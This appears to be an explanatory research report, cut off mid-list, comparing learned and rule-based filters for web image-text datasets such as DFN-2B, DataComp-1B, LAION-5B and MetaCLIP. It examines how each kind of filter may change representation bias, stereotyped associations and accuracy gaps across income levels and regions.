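# Do learned data filters increase social bias in image-text training sets more than rule-based filters?

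## How web image-text datasets are filtered and what is meant by bias

An image-text dataset is a large collection of images, each paired with text that accompanied it on the web. Developers use these datasets to train models that connect images with language, including image classifiers, image search and text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion. They usually filter the pairs before training. Since about 2021, the filter has often been a neural network that scores each pair. Earlier pipelines relied more on fixed rules.

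Researchers have not settled whether learned filters add more social bias to training data than rule-based filters do. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 trained models and linked the highest measured bias to a dataset built with a network trained specifically to filter data. Results differ under other measures of bias, and few experiments directly compare a learned filter with a rule-based one.

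### What a CLIP model learns

Most of this research concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) models. OpenAI researchers introduced the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). A CLIP model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (a long list of numbers).

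Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N image-caption pairs allows N × N possible matches, of which only N are real. The training procedure adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the N real pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs point apart. For an image vector u and a text vector v, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

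Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. After training, a CLIP model can sort images into classes without labelled examples. The user writes each class name as a caption, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification and use it to evaluate most CLIP models.

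The method needs no human labelling, so it scales to billions of images. It also relies entirely on web captions to teach the model what a doctor, a wedding or a stove looks like.

### Where the pairs come from

Web image-text datasets are usually built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A script finds image tags with alt-text, a short description that browsers can show when an image fails to load and that screen readers read aloud to blind users. Each image is then paired with its alt-text.

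Alt-text is often missing or uninformative. *Who's in and who's out* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images that had it, 10.9% had an uninformative description such as "blank". Many site owners write alt-text to improve their search rankings, so even a full sentence may describe a product line more than the picture.

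CommonPool is the main public candidate pool, the collection from which a filter chooses. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built it for *DataComp*, a benchmark that fixes the training code and has entrants compete on their choice of data. They extracted about 88 billion links with alt-text, tried to download some 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion image-text pairs. Removing sexual and other unsafe content left 13.6 billion pairs, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random. They also blurred the faces that a detector found.

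The safety step used two trained networks, a toxicity classifier for the text and a classifier built on CLIP vectors for the images. This affects any later comparison, because even the "unfiltered" pool, and so every dataset drawn from it, has already been through some learned filtering.

Developers then discard most of what remains because doing so produces better models from the same amount of training. Gadre and colleagues trained each model on 12.8 billion samples, counting repeats. One pass over the whole pool produced a model with 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition. About nine passes over a selected 1.4 billion pairs produced one with 79.2%. Shrinking the pool at random never helped, so the gain came from the choice of pairs rather than the smaller size.

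### From fixed rules to trained filters

The simplest filters use rules that involve no judgement about whether a caption fits its image. The "basic" filter that Gadre and colleagues tested keeps a pair if the caption is in English and has more than two words and five characters, and if the image's shorter side exceeds 200 pixels and its aspect ratio is below three. It kept 298 million pairs from a pool of 1.28 billion. Rules can also select pairs using a word list. OpenAI assembled the 400 million pairs for the original CLIP by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

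More advanced filters use an existing CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity of each image and its caption, known as the CLIP score, and drop every pair below a threshold. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) first applied a few rules, such as a minimum of five characters of text and five kilobytes of image data. They then required a score of at least 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. These thresholds removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs. Scores from different CLIP models are not directly comparable. In CommonPool, the top 30% of pairs begins at 0.281 under one of OpenAI's CLIP models and at 0.243 under a larger one.

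A third approach selects images that resemble a trusted collection. Gadre and colleagues computed CLIP vectors for the pool's images and grouped them into 100,000 clusters. They then found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image and kept only the pool images in those clusters. This step doesn't use captions, although rules on language and caption length run before it. DataComp-1B, the 1.4-billion-pair dataset used for the 79.2% result, contains the pairs that pass this test and rank in the top 30% by CLIP score.

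In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2024) train networks specifically to choose data, and judge each data filtering network (DFN) by the models trained on the data it selects. Their best DFN is a CLIP model that scores image-text pairs by cosine similarity, just as a CLIP-score filter does, but they trained it on different examples.

Gadre and colleagues found a photograph of a bicycle in the raw pool with the caption "IMG_2187.jpg". To show how the filters differ, the table gives each filter's likely decision on that pair and on the same photograph with an invented Indonesian caption that means "old bicycle in front of a shop".

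| Filter | "IMG_2187.jpg" | "Sepeda tua di depan toko" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | Discarded, too few words | Discarded, not English |
| CLIP score alone | Probably discarded, since the text does not describe the picture | Uncertain: accurate, but OpenAI's model learned mainly from English |
| ImageNet clustering | The image would probably pass, but the earlier caption rules discard the pair | The image would probably pass, but the earlier language rule discards the pair |
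| Data filtering network | Probably discarded | Uncertain, depends on the captions in the filter's own training set |

The Indonesian caption is the more instructive example because a simple language rule removes a good description without using a scoring network. A rule-based filter is therefore not a neutral baseline. Dropping the language rule does not fully solve the problem, though. Gadre and colleagues found that the share of English captions rises with the CLIP score, so a score threshold also filters partly by language.

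### A loose use of "heuristic"

The literature often divides filters into "heuristic" and "neural" ones, which is misleading because some filters labelled heuristic use learned models. Ghate and colleagues class versions of CommonPool and DataComp as heuristic and contrast them with the "automated" DFN. Fang and colleagues describe DataComp-1B as a mix of CLIP filtering and "clustering-based heuristics". But both parts of the DataComp-1B recipe use OpenAI's CLIP model, one for its scores and the other for the vectors it clusters. A finding that DFN data leads to more bias than DataComp-1B data therefore compares two learned filters and provides little evidence about rule-based ones.

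The more useful distinction is whether a trained network makes the filtering decision. CLIP-score thresholds, ImageNet clustering and DFNs are learned filters in this sense. Rule-based filters use caption length, image size, language or word lists. The distinction is not exact, because language detectors are also trained models, but they output a language rather than a quality score.

### Three meanings of bias

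Researchers use "bias" for at least three different things.

**Representation bias** is a skew in how often a group appears in the data, or in how often a model prefers one group's label by default. Hong and colleagues ran a sample of CommonPool through Amazon's face-analysis software and looked at the roughly 11,000 images with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before CLIP filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The labels are the software's estimates, so the result concerns apparent gender.

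**Association bias** is a model's tendency to associate a group with particular traits, occupations, or pleasant or unpleasant ideas. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenAI's CLIP labelled images of men "executive" or "doctor" more often than images of women. Tests of intrinsic bias look for these associations in the model's vectors, without giving the model a task. For example, they check whether flowers are closer to pleasant words than insects are, then make the same comparison with groups of people. The 131-model comparison uses tests of this kind.

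**Performance disparity** is a difference in accuracy between groups, regions or income levels. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that a CLIP model recognised 85.8% of everyday objects photographed in Europe and 78.7% of those photographed in Africa. It recognised 95% of stoves photographed in the Americas and 67% of those photographed in East Asia.

### The standard test sets

Four image collections recur in this research. Filter designers most often try to raise accuracy on ImageNet, whose usual version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Some filters also use ImageNet to choose data, as in the clustering step, so a high score partly reflects data chosen to resemble the test. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) cites an estimate that 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States.

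Dollar Street and GeoDE test how well models recognize household and everyday objects from around the world. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries, with each household's monthly income, which ranges from $26.99 to $19,671. GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, spread almost evenly over six world regions. Paid workers took the GeoDE photographs on request, which avoids the web's skew towards striking pictures. DataComp reports accuracy for the worst-scoring income group on Dollar Street and the worst-scoring region on GeoDE.

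FairFace contains 108,501 faces, roughly balanced over seven racial categories and also labelled for gender and age. Three crowd workers judged each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted a label when at least two agreed, so the labels record how strangers perceived each person. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how models associate healthcare jobs with groups, still relies on FairFace because of its demographic balance. Researchers can use FairFace to measure a model's accuracy by group, or to see which unflattering labels it gives to which groups.

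### Why the measures come apart

*CLIP the Bias* (2024) treats representation as a first-order statistic, how often a group appears, and association as a second-order statistic, how often a group appears together with something else. A filter can reduce bias in one while increasing it in the other. Suppose a pool holds 600 pictures of men and 400 of women, and a tenth of each group has the caption "doctor". A filter keeps 300 pictures of each group, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women have that caption. Representation is now equal, but the caption is three times as common for men as for women, when before it was equally common for both. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning worked well against representation bias and less well against association bias.

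A model can have a smaller accuracy gap between groups than another model but apply harmful labels to one group more often. Gadre and colleagues tested two of their best models on FairFace, one trained on DataComp-1B and the other on CLIP-filtered CommonPool data plus four outside datasets. The second model recognised the labelled gender of Black men 89.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the first, which matched its own accuracy for Black women. But it also gave crime-related labels such as "thief" to 18.4% of Black faces, compared with 4.4% for the first model, and to 16.8% of White faces, compared with 24.3%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the outside datasets contain unblurred faces.

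Even two tests of the same kind of bias can disagree. Among the DataComp models, those with higher average accuracy had a larger accuracy gap between the average and the poorest households on Dollar Street, but GeoDE showed no such pattern across regions. A filter that raises average accuracy may therefore look harmless by region and harmful by income. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that as they scaled training to 100 billion pairs, scores on common Western-centric benchmarks levelled off while scores on tests of cultural diversity improved more. They also found that quality filters such as CLIP, normally used to raise performance, may reduce the cultural diversity of the data.

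## How a data filtering network is built and why it raises accuracy

Fang and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published their data filtering network in 2023 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024. At the time, their datasets produced the most accurate CLIP models for a given amount of computation. Newer models are more accurate, but developers still train on the data, and later filters use much of the same method.

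### The recipe

The filter is a ViT-B/32, a small vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of 32-pixel squares. Fang and colleagues built and applied it in four steps:

1. They started from the weights of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model.
2. They trained the network on HQITP-350M, a private collection of 357 million image-text pairs with human-verified captions.
3. They fine-tuned it on three standard research datasets. COCO and Flickr30k contain photographs with captions by crowd workers. ImageNet has only class labels, which they turned into captions with templates such as "a photo of a bicycle".
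4. They scored every pair in CommonPool, as a CLIP-score filter would, and kept the top 15%.

The roughly 1.9 billion pairs that remain are DFN-2B. The larger DFN-5B combines these with the pairs the same network kept from another 30 billion web pairs. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the CLIP models.

The network scores each pair on its own, so developers can split a huge pool across many machines. A pair's score also doesn't depend on what else the filter has kept, so a photograph of a kitchen in Nairobi gets the same score however many similar pictures have already passed.

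### Why an accurate model can be a poor filter

To test whether better CLIP models make better filters, Fang and colleagues used a range of them to filter a 128-million-pair version of CommonPool, then trained a new model on each selection. A filter's own ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One network with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's models filtered about as well as they did.

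The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues took 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a public set of cleaned web captions, and replaced a growing share of them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. As that share rose, the network's ImageNet accuracy declined steadily. Its performance as a filter dropped as soon as they added even a small share of unfiltered pairs, and from then on the datasets it selected were only slightly better than unfiltered data. They did not test why, but a likely reason is that a network trained on unfiltered pairs learns to match a photo of a bicycle with a caption like "IMG_2187.jpg" and then gives high scores to similar captions.

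A later paper, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026), qualifies both findings. The team trained a CLIP model on an unfiltered pool of 11.49 million pairs, used it to select the top 30%, trained a new model on that selection, and repeated the process. The average score on DataComp's 38 tasks rose from 13.5% for the first model to 15.6% for the fourth, compared with 15.8% for a model trained on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP. So a network trained on raw data can become a useful filter after several rounds, at least on a pool about a thousandth the size of CommonPool.

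Nicolicioiu and colleagues also found that, within one training run, a model filters better as it becomes more accurate. This is compatible with the earlier result because Fang and colleagues compared networks trained on different datasets, and differences between the datasets can outweigh any effect of accuracy.

The type of network used as a filter also affects accuracy. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from Common Crawl pictures and kept the images it classified as ImageNet-like. A model trained on those images reached 26.6% on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% without filtering and 28.9% with a CLIP filter trained on Conceptual 12M. They point out that such a classifier contains an explicit assumption about what good data looks like, while a CLIP filter is more flexible because it only compares an image with its caption. They give up some of that flexibility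 in their final recipe by fine-tuning the CLIP filter on ImageNet.

### How large the gains were

The fairest comparison uses DataComp's largest setting, which fixes the candidate pool, the model (a ViT-L/14) and the number of training samples seen (12.8 billion). The model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet, and the one trained on DataComp-1B reached 79.2%. Their average scores over all 38 tasks were much closer, at 0.669 and 0.663.

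Judging by the averages that Fang and colleagues give for groups of tasks, ten of the 38 tasks account for about 0.5 of the 0.6-point gain in the overall average. The ImageNet score rose by 2.2 points. Scores on six related test sets, which check whether ImageNet skills carry over to images such as sketches and unusual viewpoints, rose by 0.9 points on average. Scores on three retrieval tests rose by 4.1 points on average, but the filter had seen the training images for two of them, COCO and Flickr30k. Scores on the other 28 tasks barely changed on average.

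A gap of 0.6 points is also close to the variation between repeated runs. *MobileCLIP2* (Faghri, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) repeated several training runs five times and found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points in the 38-task average. Those runs used only 12 million images, so the variation may be smaller at full scale. The ImageNet gain is less likely to be due to chance, because it also appeared, and was larger, in DataComp's two smaller settings.

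HQITP-350M was more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. When Fang and colleagues added its 357 million pairs to DFN-2B, ImageNet accuracy went from 81.4% to 81.3% and the average score from 0.669 to 0.670. When they added the same pairs to a dataset filtered with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy was only 77.4% and the average score 0.654. In this recipe, the private collection therefore affects the final model mainly through the filter's choice of about two billion other pairs.

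### Fine-tuning and the target of the filter

Fine-tuning the filter affected ImageNet accuracy more than any other change to it that Fang and colleagues tested. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning in three of their settings and in *Filter Like You Test* (2025), which rebuilt the recipe with Conceptual 12M because the original collection is private. Each figure is the score of a model trained on the data the filter selected.

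| Setting | ImageNet, filter not fine-tuned | ImageNet, filter fine-tuned | 38-task average, not fine-tuned | 38-task average, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion pairs, ViT-B/16 | 0.624 | 0.678 | 0.550 | 0.560 |
| 12.8 billion pairs, ViT-B/16 | 0.729 | 0.762 | 0.612 | 0.609 |
| 12.8 billion pairs, ViT-L/14 | 0.787 | 0.814 | 0.666 | 0.669 |
| *Filter Like You Test*, 128 million pairs, ViT-B/32 | 0.297 | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.348 |

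ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.7 to 5.4 points, while the change in the average across all tasks ranged from −0.3 to +1.5 points. In the second row, the average fell even though ImageNet, its six related tests and the retrieval tests all improved, so the remaining 28 tasks must have lost a little over one point on average. Most of these results come from single training runs, so the small fall could be chance, but ImageNet accuracy rose more than the average in every row.

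Fang and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning acts "as a regularizer to induce datasets similar to the fine-tuning dataset". To check that this differs from simply training on ImageNet, they added ImageNet itself to the training data. ImageNet accuracy rose to 75.7%, but accuracy on artistic renderings of the same classes fell from 72.4% to 70.3%. With the fine-tuned filter, ImageNet accuracy rose only to 67.8%, but accuracy on the renderings also rose, to 74.3%. The filter still chose from a varied web pool, so the selected data kept some of that variety while shifting towards ImageNet.

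A DFN scores how well a caption fits an image, based on what it learned from HQITP-350M, COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet. Fang and colleagues judged the filter by DataComp's 38 tasks. Only two of these, Dollar Street and GeoDE, concern income or region, and none tests how a model treats people of different genders or races, so a filter could change social bias considerably without changing the results used to choose it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to optimise directly for dataset quality, and that alignment between image and text is a "weak" proxy for it.

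Automation could tie filters even more closely to the benchmark. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an AI agent, Claude Code, writes a filter for DataComp's smallest pool, receives the benchmark score of a model trained on the filtered data, and revises the filter. Each cycle takes about four hours on one H100 chip. A measure of bias would affect the agent's choices only if researchers added it to the benchmark score.

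### What the developers reported about social bias

The paper and its appendices don't measure gender or racial bias or test for stereotypes. They also don't describe who appears in HQITP-350M or where its pictures came from. The published tables combine results on Dollar Street and GeoDE with results on other tasks, so the paper doesn't show how the models did on either one.

Those two scores are on Apple's pages for the released models: *DFN Models + Data*, *DFN2B CLIP ViT L 14*, *DFN2B CLIP ViT L 14 39B* and *DFN5B CLIP ViT H 14 378*. By DataComp's convention, each is the score for the worst-scoring group, and a Dollar Street answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses.

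| Model and data | Training samples | ImageNet | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 12.8 billion | 76.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 12.8 billion | 81.4% | 68.8% | 91.0% |
| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 39 billion | 82.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 44 billion | 84.2% | 71.7% | 93.6% |

Larger models did better on all three tests. Training the ViT-L/14 for longer raised its ImageNet and GeoDE scores but slightly lowered its Dollar Street score. The drop would be five pictures if the Dollar Street group contained 856 photographs, a size that fits all four reported figures. The scores are weak evidence about the filter because every model in the table was trained on DFN data, and the pages don't give the results for richer households or other regions needed to calculate a performance disparity. None of the four pages has a section on bias or limitations.

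The dataset's own page has even less detail. An early version of *datafilteringnetworks_2b*, which is under Alex Fang's username, apf1, had a 337-byte README file, about the length of two sentences, and three files of index numbers. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, lists an update in February 2025. Fang explains in the discussion thread *When will dfn2b be released?* that the index numbers identify pairs in CommonPool, which users download separately.

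This form of release makes an outside audit possible, because anyone can compare the pairs the network kept with those it discarded and calculate pass rates for different groups. But CommonPool consists of links, and many no longer work. Nicolicioiu and colleagues could still download 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* recovered only 8.77 million. The missing pairs may not be a random sample, so an audit becomes less reliable the longer researchers wait.

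### Filters in use in 2025 and 2026

DFN data is still in use. At one point, Hugging Face counted about 7.1 million downloads in a month for the largest DFN-5B model. Faghri and colleagues at Apple used training images from DFN data to build MobileCLIP2, a family of small models for phones. They also trained a caption generator on DFN-2B and used two CLIP models trained on the same dataset as "teachers" whose outputs the small models learn to imitate. Any skew that the filter introduced could reach the small models through the images, the teachers or the captions.

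In their experiments, the choice of filter still mattered, but less, when training also used teacher models and synthetic captions. With plain training on 12 million pairs, replacing DataComp-1B data with DFN-5B data raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points, from 44.6% to 49.9%. With the added techniques, the gain was 1.4 points, from 61.6% to 63.0%.

Other developers inherit learned filtering from older datasets. *TuringViT* (2026) starts from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, both filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. Its pipeline removes poor images by rule, generates new captions, and then scores each image-caption pair with another network. A caption scores well only if it fits its own image better than it fits other images, so vague descriptions that would suit many pictures score poorly. *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*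 (2025) introduces a new scoring method, which rates training examples by how much they help a model imitate the weights of an existing one. It reports better results than a rule-based filter that uses caption length, image size and language.

Text-to-image generators need different data, and their developers often filter images for appearance. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training such generators, uses an aesthetic filter and several classifiers for sexual content. Its developers also recorded data about faces and ran an ethics audit on 5 million images, so its documentation goes further than DFN-2B's. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reduced about 10 billion raw pairs to 1.3 billion by filtering on file information and image content and then removing duplicates. Its developers then added data on rare objects and under-represented styles, which were still sparse in the web data.

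More filtering does not always help. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares an image generator trained on a cleaned and recaptioned version of LAION's data with one trained on the same data after an additional filter, which limited properties such as brightness and aspect ratio. The starting data had already passed LAION's CLIP-score threshold. The additional filter lowered overall quality, and the score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The researchers dropped the filter to keep broad coverage. It consisted largely of fixed rules, so the result is a warning about narrow selection in general rather than learned filters in particular.

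The main alternative to a learned filter is metadata balancing, which Meta's MetaCLIP datasets use. As Ghate and colleagues describe it, MetaCLIP starts with a raw pool from Common Crawl and balances it using a list of concepts derived from OpenAI's list for the original CLIP. A program searches the captions for each entry and limits how many pairs any common entry can contribute. If two million captions contain "wedding" and 3,000 contain "samovar", a limit of 20,000 pairs per entry keeps about 20,000 for "wedding" and all 3,000 for "samovar". Unlike with a DFN, whether a pair is kept depends on what else is in the dataset. The filter is rule-based, but the choice of word list still determines which concepts it protects.

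Balancing produced lower scores than the DFN on standard benchmarks. Fang and colleagues report that a MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 scored 80.5% on ImageNet and 0.667 on average, while their own ViT-H/14, trained on DFN-5B, scored 83.4% and 0.698, even though the MetaCLIP model used higher-resolution images. The two models also differ in their candidate pools and amount of training, so the gap is not purely an effect of the filter.

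Meta extended the approach to other languages in 2025. *MetaCLIP 2* uses word lists for 329 Wikipedia languages and matches captions separately in each, so an accurate Indonesian caption can count towards the Indonesian list. The dataset has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English. Adding the other languages reduced English performance for models up to the size of ViT-L/14, but not for ViT-H/14.

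## Why a learned score could change who and what is in the data

A filter that scores how well a caption fits its image could change the make-up of a dataset through at least four mechanisms, even though it contains no instruction about gender, race or region. Each mechanism leads to a different prediction, so researchers can test them separately.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Could a rule-based filter do the same? |
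|---|---|---|
| A threshold magnifies a small gap in average score | Pass rates differ between groups, and the ratio worsens as the filter gets stricter | Yes, if groups differ in something the rule measures, such as image size |
| Pairs that fit a stereotype or a typical view score higher | Associations grow stronger, even if each group's share stays the same | Mostly not, because rules do not compare the image with the caption |
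| The filter's own training data has gaps | Accurate pairs on unfamiliar subjects fail, and a filter trained on other data discards different ones | Only through choices such as a word list |
| Developers choose filters by benchmark scores | The data shifts towards the objects and language of the benchmarks | Yes, but rules have fewer settings to tune |

### From a small gap in scores to a larger gap in pass rates

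Most learned filters keep the pairs above a threshold, so a group's pass rate depends on how many of its pairs have very high scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two groups' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread, and the second group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. This gap is so small that a random pair from the first group would score higher than a random pair from the second only 56% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the second group makes up 20% of the pool.

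| Pass rate, first group | Pass rate, second group | Ratio | Second group's share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.4% | 0.78 | 16.3% |
| 15% | 10.8% | 0.72 | 15.3% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 | 14.0% |

The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end, so the same shift in scores removes a larger proportion of the pairs above a high threshold than above a low one.

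The result also depends on both groups' scores being equally spread out. If the second group's scores were 20% more spread out, its pass rates would be 27.3%, 15.1% and 6.2%. The loosest filter would then under-represent the group and the strictest would over-represent it, so average scores alone don't predict which group loses more.

*Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) found that CLIP scores for household photographs tended to rise with household income, with a rank correlation of 0.35. About 75% of images from the lowest income band scored below 0.25, and the poorest quarter of the data had the lowest average score under all three CLIP models tested. Scores peaked in the upper-middle band rather than among the richest households. The photographs were not web images with alt-text, so the study doesn't show how many web pairs a filter would discard because of income.

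Ghate and colleagues linked more bias to DFN data than to other datasets, but overall strictness alone can't explain a higher level of bias in DFN data than in DataComp-1B. Fang and colleagues' DFN kept the top 15% of CommonPool, while DataComp-1B contains 1.4 billion of the same 12.8 billion pairs, or about 11%. However, the DFN had the stricter score threshold, because DataComp-1B's threshold kept the top 30% and image clustering accounted for the rest of the reduction. The two filters also used different networks, so the gap in average score may differ between them.

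Fixed rules have thresholds too, such as the minimum of five characters of text that Schuhmann and colleagues required. The Chinese name for Peking duck, 北京烤鸭, has four characters, so an accurate Chinese caption could fail this test when its English translation would pass. Their minimum of five kilobytes of image data could similarly remove more pictures from places where people upload small, heavily compressed files. But because these rules measure only text length and file size, they affect a group only to the extent that its pairs differ in those respects, while a learned score can depend on the people and objects in the picture.

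Developers can offset a gap in average score by using different thresholds for different groups. Schuhmann and colleagues did something similar for language. They scored non-English captions with a separate multilingual model and used a lower cut-off for them. This is harder for gender or income because image-text pairs from the web don't come with those labels.

### Stereotypes and typical images

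A filter can strengthen associations without changing each group's share of the data. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pictures captioned "nurse", of which 800 show women, and 1,000 captioned "engineer", of which 800 show men. If a filter keeps 20% of the pairs that fit the stereotype and 12% of those that contradict it, 160 female and 24 male nurses remain, along with 160 male and 24 female engineers. Women's share of the nurses rises from 80% to 87%, but an audit that only counted men and women would miss the change because women still make up half of the people in the data.

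A rule that uses only the caption can't have this effect, because it treats every picture captioned "nurse" the same way, so the proportion of women among them stays at 80%. A rule about image size would change that proportion only if pictures of male and female nurses tended to differ in size. A learned score can change it because the score depends on the image and caption together, which is the clearest theoretical difference between the two types of filter.

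In an appendix to their 2022 paper on LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues warned that filtering by cosine similarity "might exacerbate those biases already contained by CLIP". They cited an earlier audit by Birhane and others, which had found examples of malicious captions that scored higher than harmless ones. Schuhmann and colleagues did not measure how often this happened in LAION-5B, so their warning is a hypothesis based on known examples.

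*Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) tested the score more systematically. The researchers gave each image a good and a bad caption and checked how accurately several metrics told them apart. The accuracy of CLIPScore, which rates a caption by its CLIP similarity to the image, differed significantly between images of men and images of women for more than half of the concept words tested. Metrics that count the words a caption shares with reference captions showed no gender bias, but a web filter can't use them because web images have no reference captions.

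*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Jialu Wang and others removed gendered words from COCO captions and used the resulting captions as search queries for CLIP. About 64% of the images retrieved showed men. A filter with the same tendency would score an image captioned "a person riding a horse" higher if the rider were a man. But the 64% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of men in the collection, because picking images at random from a mostly male collection would also return mostly men.

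*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) provides some evidence against a strong stereotype effect. The researchers gave six models a few example captions in the prompt and varied the gender of the people in the examples. The gender bias of the models' captions changed substantially, but their average CLIPScore, which was between 25 and 35, changed by at most 0.67 across experiments. This suggests that biased wording has little effect on the score.

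However, two groups of image-text pairs with similar average scores can still pass a threshold at different rates. If the scores of individual captions had a standard deviation of about 3.4, a difference of 0.67 would equal the 0.2 standard deviations in the earlier illustration. The study compares average scores across prompts, so we can't tell from it whether stereotyped pairs are more common near the top of the ranking.

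The score may also favour typical images of any subject, whether or not they show people. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on computer-generated images for CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. It first divided the real images in each class into typical ones, which were the closest match to at least one other image in the class, and atypical ones, which were the closest match to none. It then used three different networks to measure how similar the generated images with high CLIP scores were to each set.

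| Network used to measure similarity | Similarity to typical images | Similarity to atypical images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.946 | 0.943 |
| MoCo | 0.934 | 0.914 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.839 | 0.805 |

The high-scoring images were closer to the typical set each time, though the difference was tiny with CLIP's own features. These figures don't isolate the effect of the score, because Liu and colleagues also found that image generators already tend to produce typical images. A random sample of the generated images might show a similar gap.

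Liu and colleagues' classification results are stronger evidence because they compare selection by CLIP score with random selection from the same pool. An ImageNet classifier fine-tuned on one million generated images reached 62.6% accuracy when the images were selected by CLIP score and 71.9% when they were selected at random. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the score's preference for typical images. However, generated images usually match their labels, so a filter has few errors to remove, whereas CLIP filtering of web pairs generally beats random selection. The experiment also didn't include social groups, so extending the result to, say, kitchens in poor households is an inference.

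### Gaps in the filter's own training data

A CLIP model can give an accurate caption a low score because its training data contained few similar images. A correctly labelled photograph of a mbira, a Zimbabwean instrument, might be filtered out for this reason. Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain that difficult but useful examples and wrongly captioned ones both produce high error during training, so a single model's score doesn't reliably separate them. They also cite evidence that OpenAI's CLIP is worse at retrieving recent images, so a filter based on it could favour older events as well as familiar places.

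Outside researchers can't easily trace such gaps to their source. Schuhmann and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data, which made their own filter's bias hard to assess. The DFN relies on another private dataset, HQITP-350M, so outsiders can inspect only the filter's fine-tuning data.

The OpenAI weights that the DFN started from still seem to have some effect after the later training. When Fang and colleagues trained the filter without them, the resulting model's ImageNet accuracy was 67.4% instead of 67.8%, and its average over 38 tasks was 0.548 instead of 0.560. These differences are small and may be partly due to chance.

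A direct test would change the filter's training data while holding constant the model size, the candidate pool and the share of pairs kept, and then compare pass rates by group. Fang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for accuracy. They trained a ViT-B/32 filter on about 30 million public pairs and compared it with OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size. On the full CommonPool, the filter trained on public data led to an ImageNet accuracy of 77.0% and an average score of 0.658, compared with 76.4% and 0.638 for OpenAI's. The comparison did not examine which people and places appeared in the pairs each filter kept, and these could differ even when benchmark results are similar.

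Repeated filtering could widen the gaps, because a model trained only on the pairs one filter kept would select the data for the next round. Nicolicioiu and colleagues warn that using only the top-scoring pairs could produce a biased set of easy examples. Their method adds the selected pairs to the full pool, which doubles their weight without removing the others. If the model selects 30% of the pool, the remaining 70% still makes up about 54% of the next training mix, so a difficult pair can influence the model and be selected in a later round. With a single hard threshold like the DFN's, the discarded pairs have no further influence on training.

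### How benchmarks shape a filter

Developers try many filters and keep the one that produces the best-scoring model. This process could skew the data even if no individual filter had an obvious bias. By the estimate cited earlier, nearly half of ImageNet's images come from the United States, and DataComp's tests use English labels and captions. A filter can therefore discard accurate pictures of African stoves, or accurate captions in Indonesian, with little effect on the model's score.

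*Filter Like You Test* makes this pressure explicit by training a filter on the ImageNet training set. Each training step works as follows:

1. A scoring network gives a weight to each web pair in a batch.
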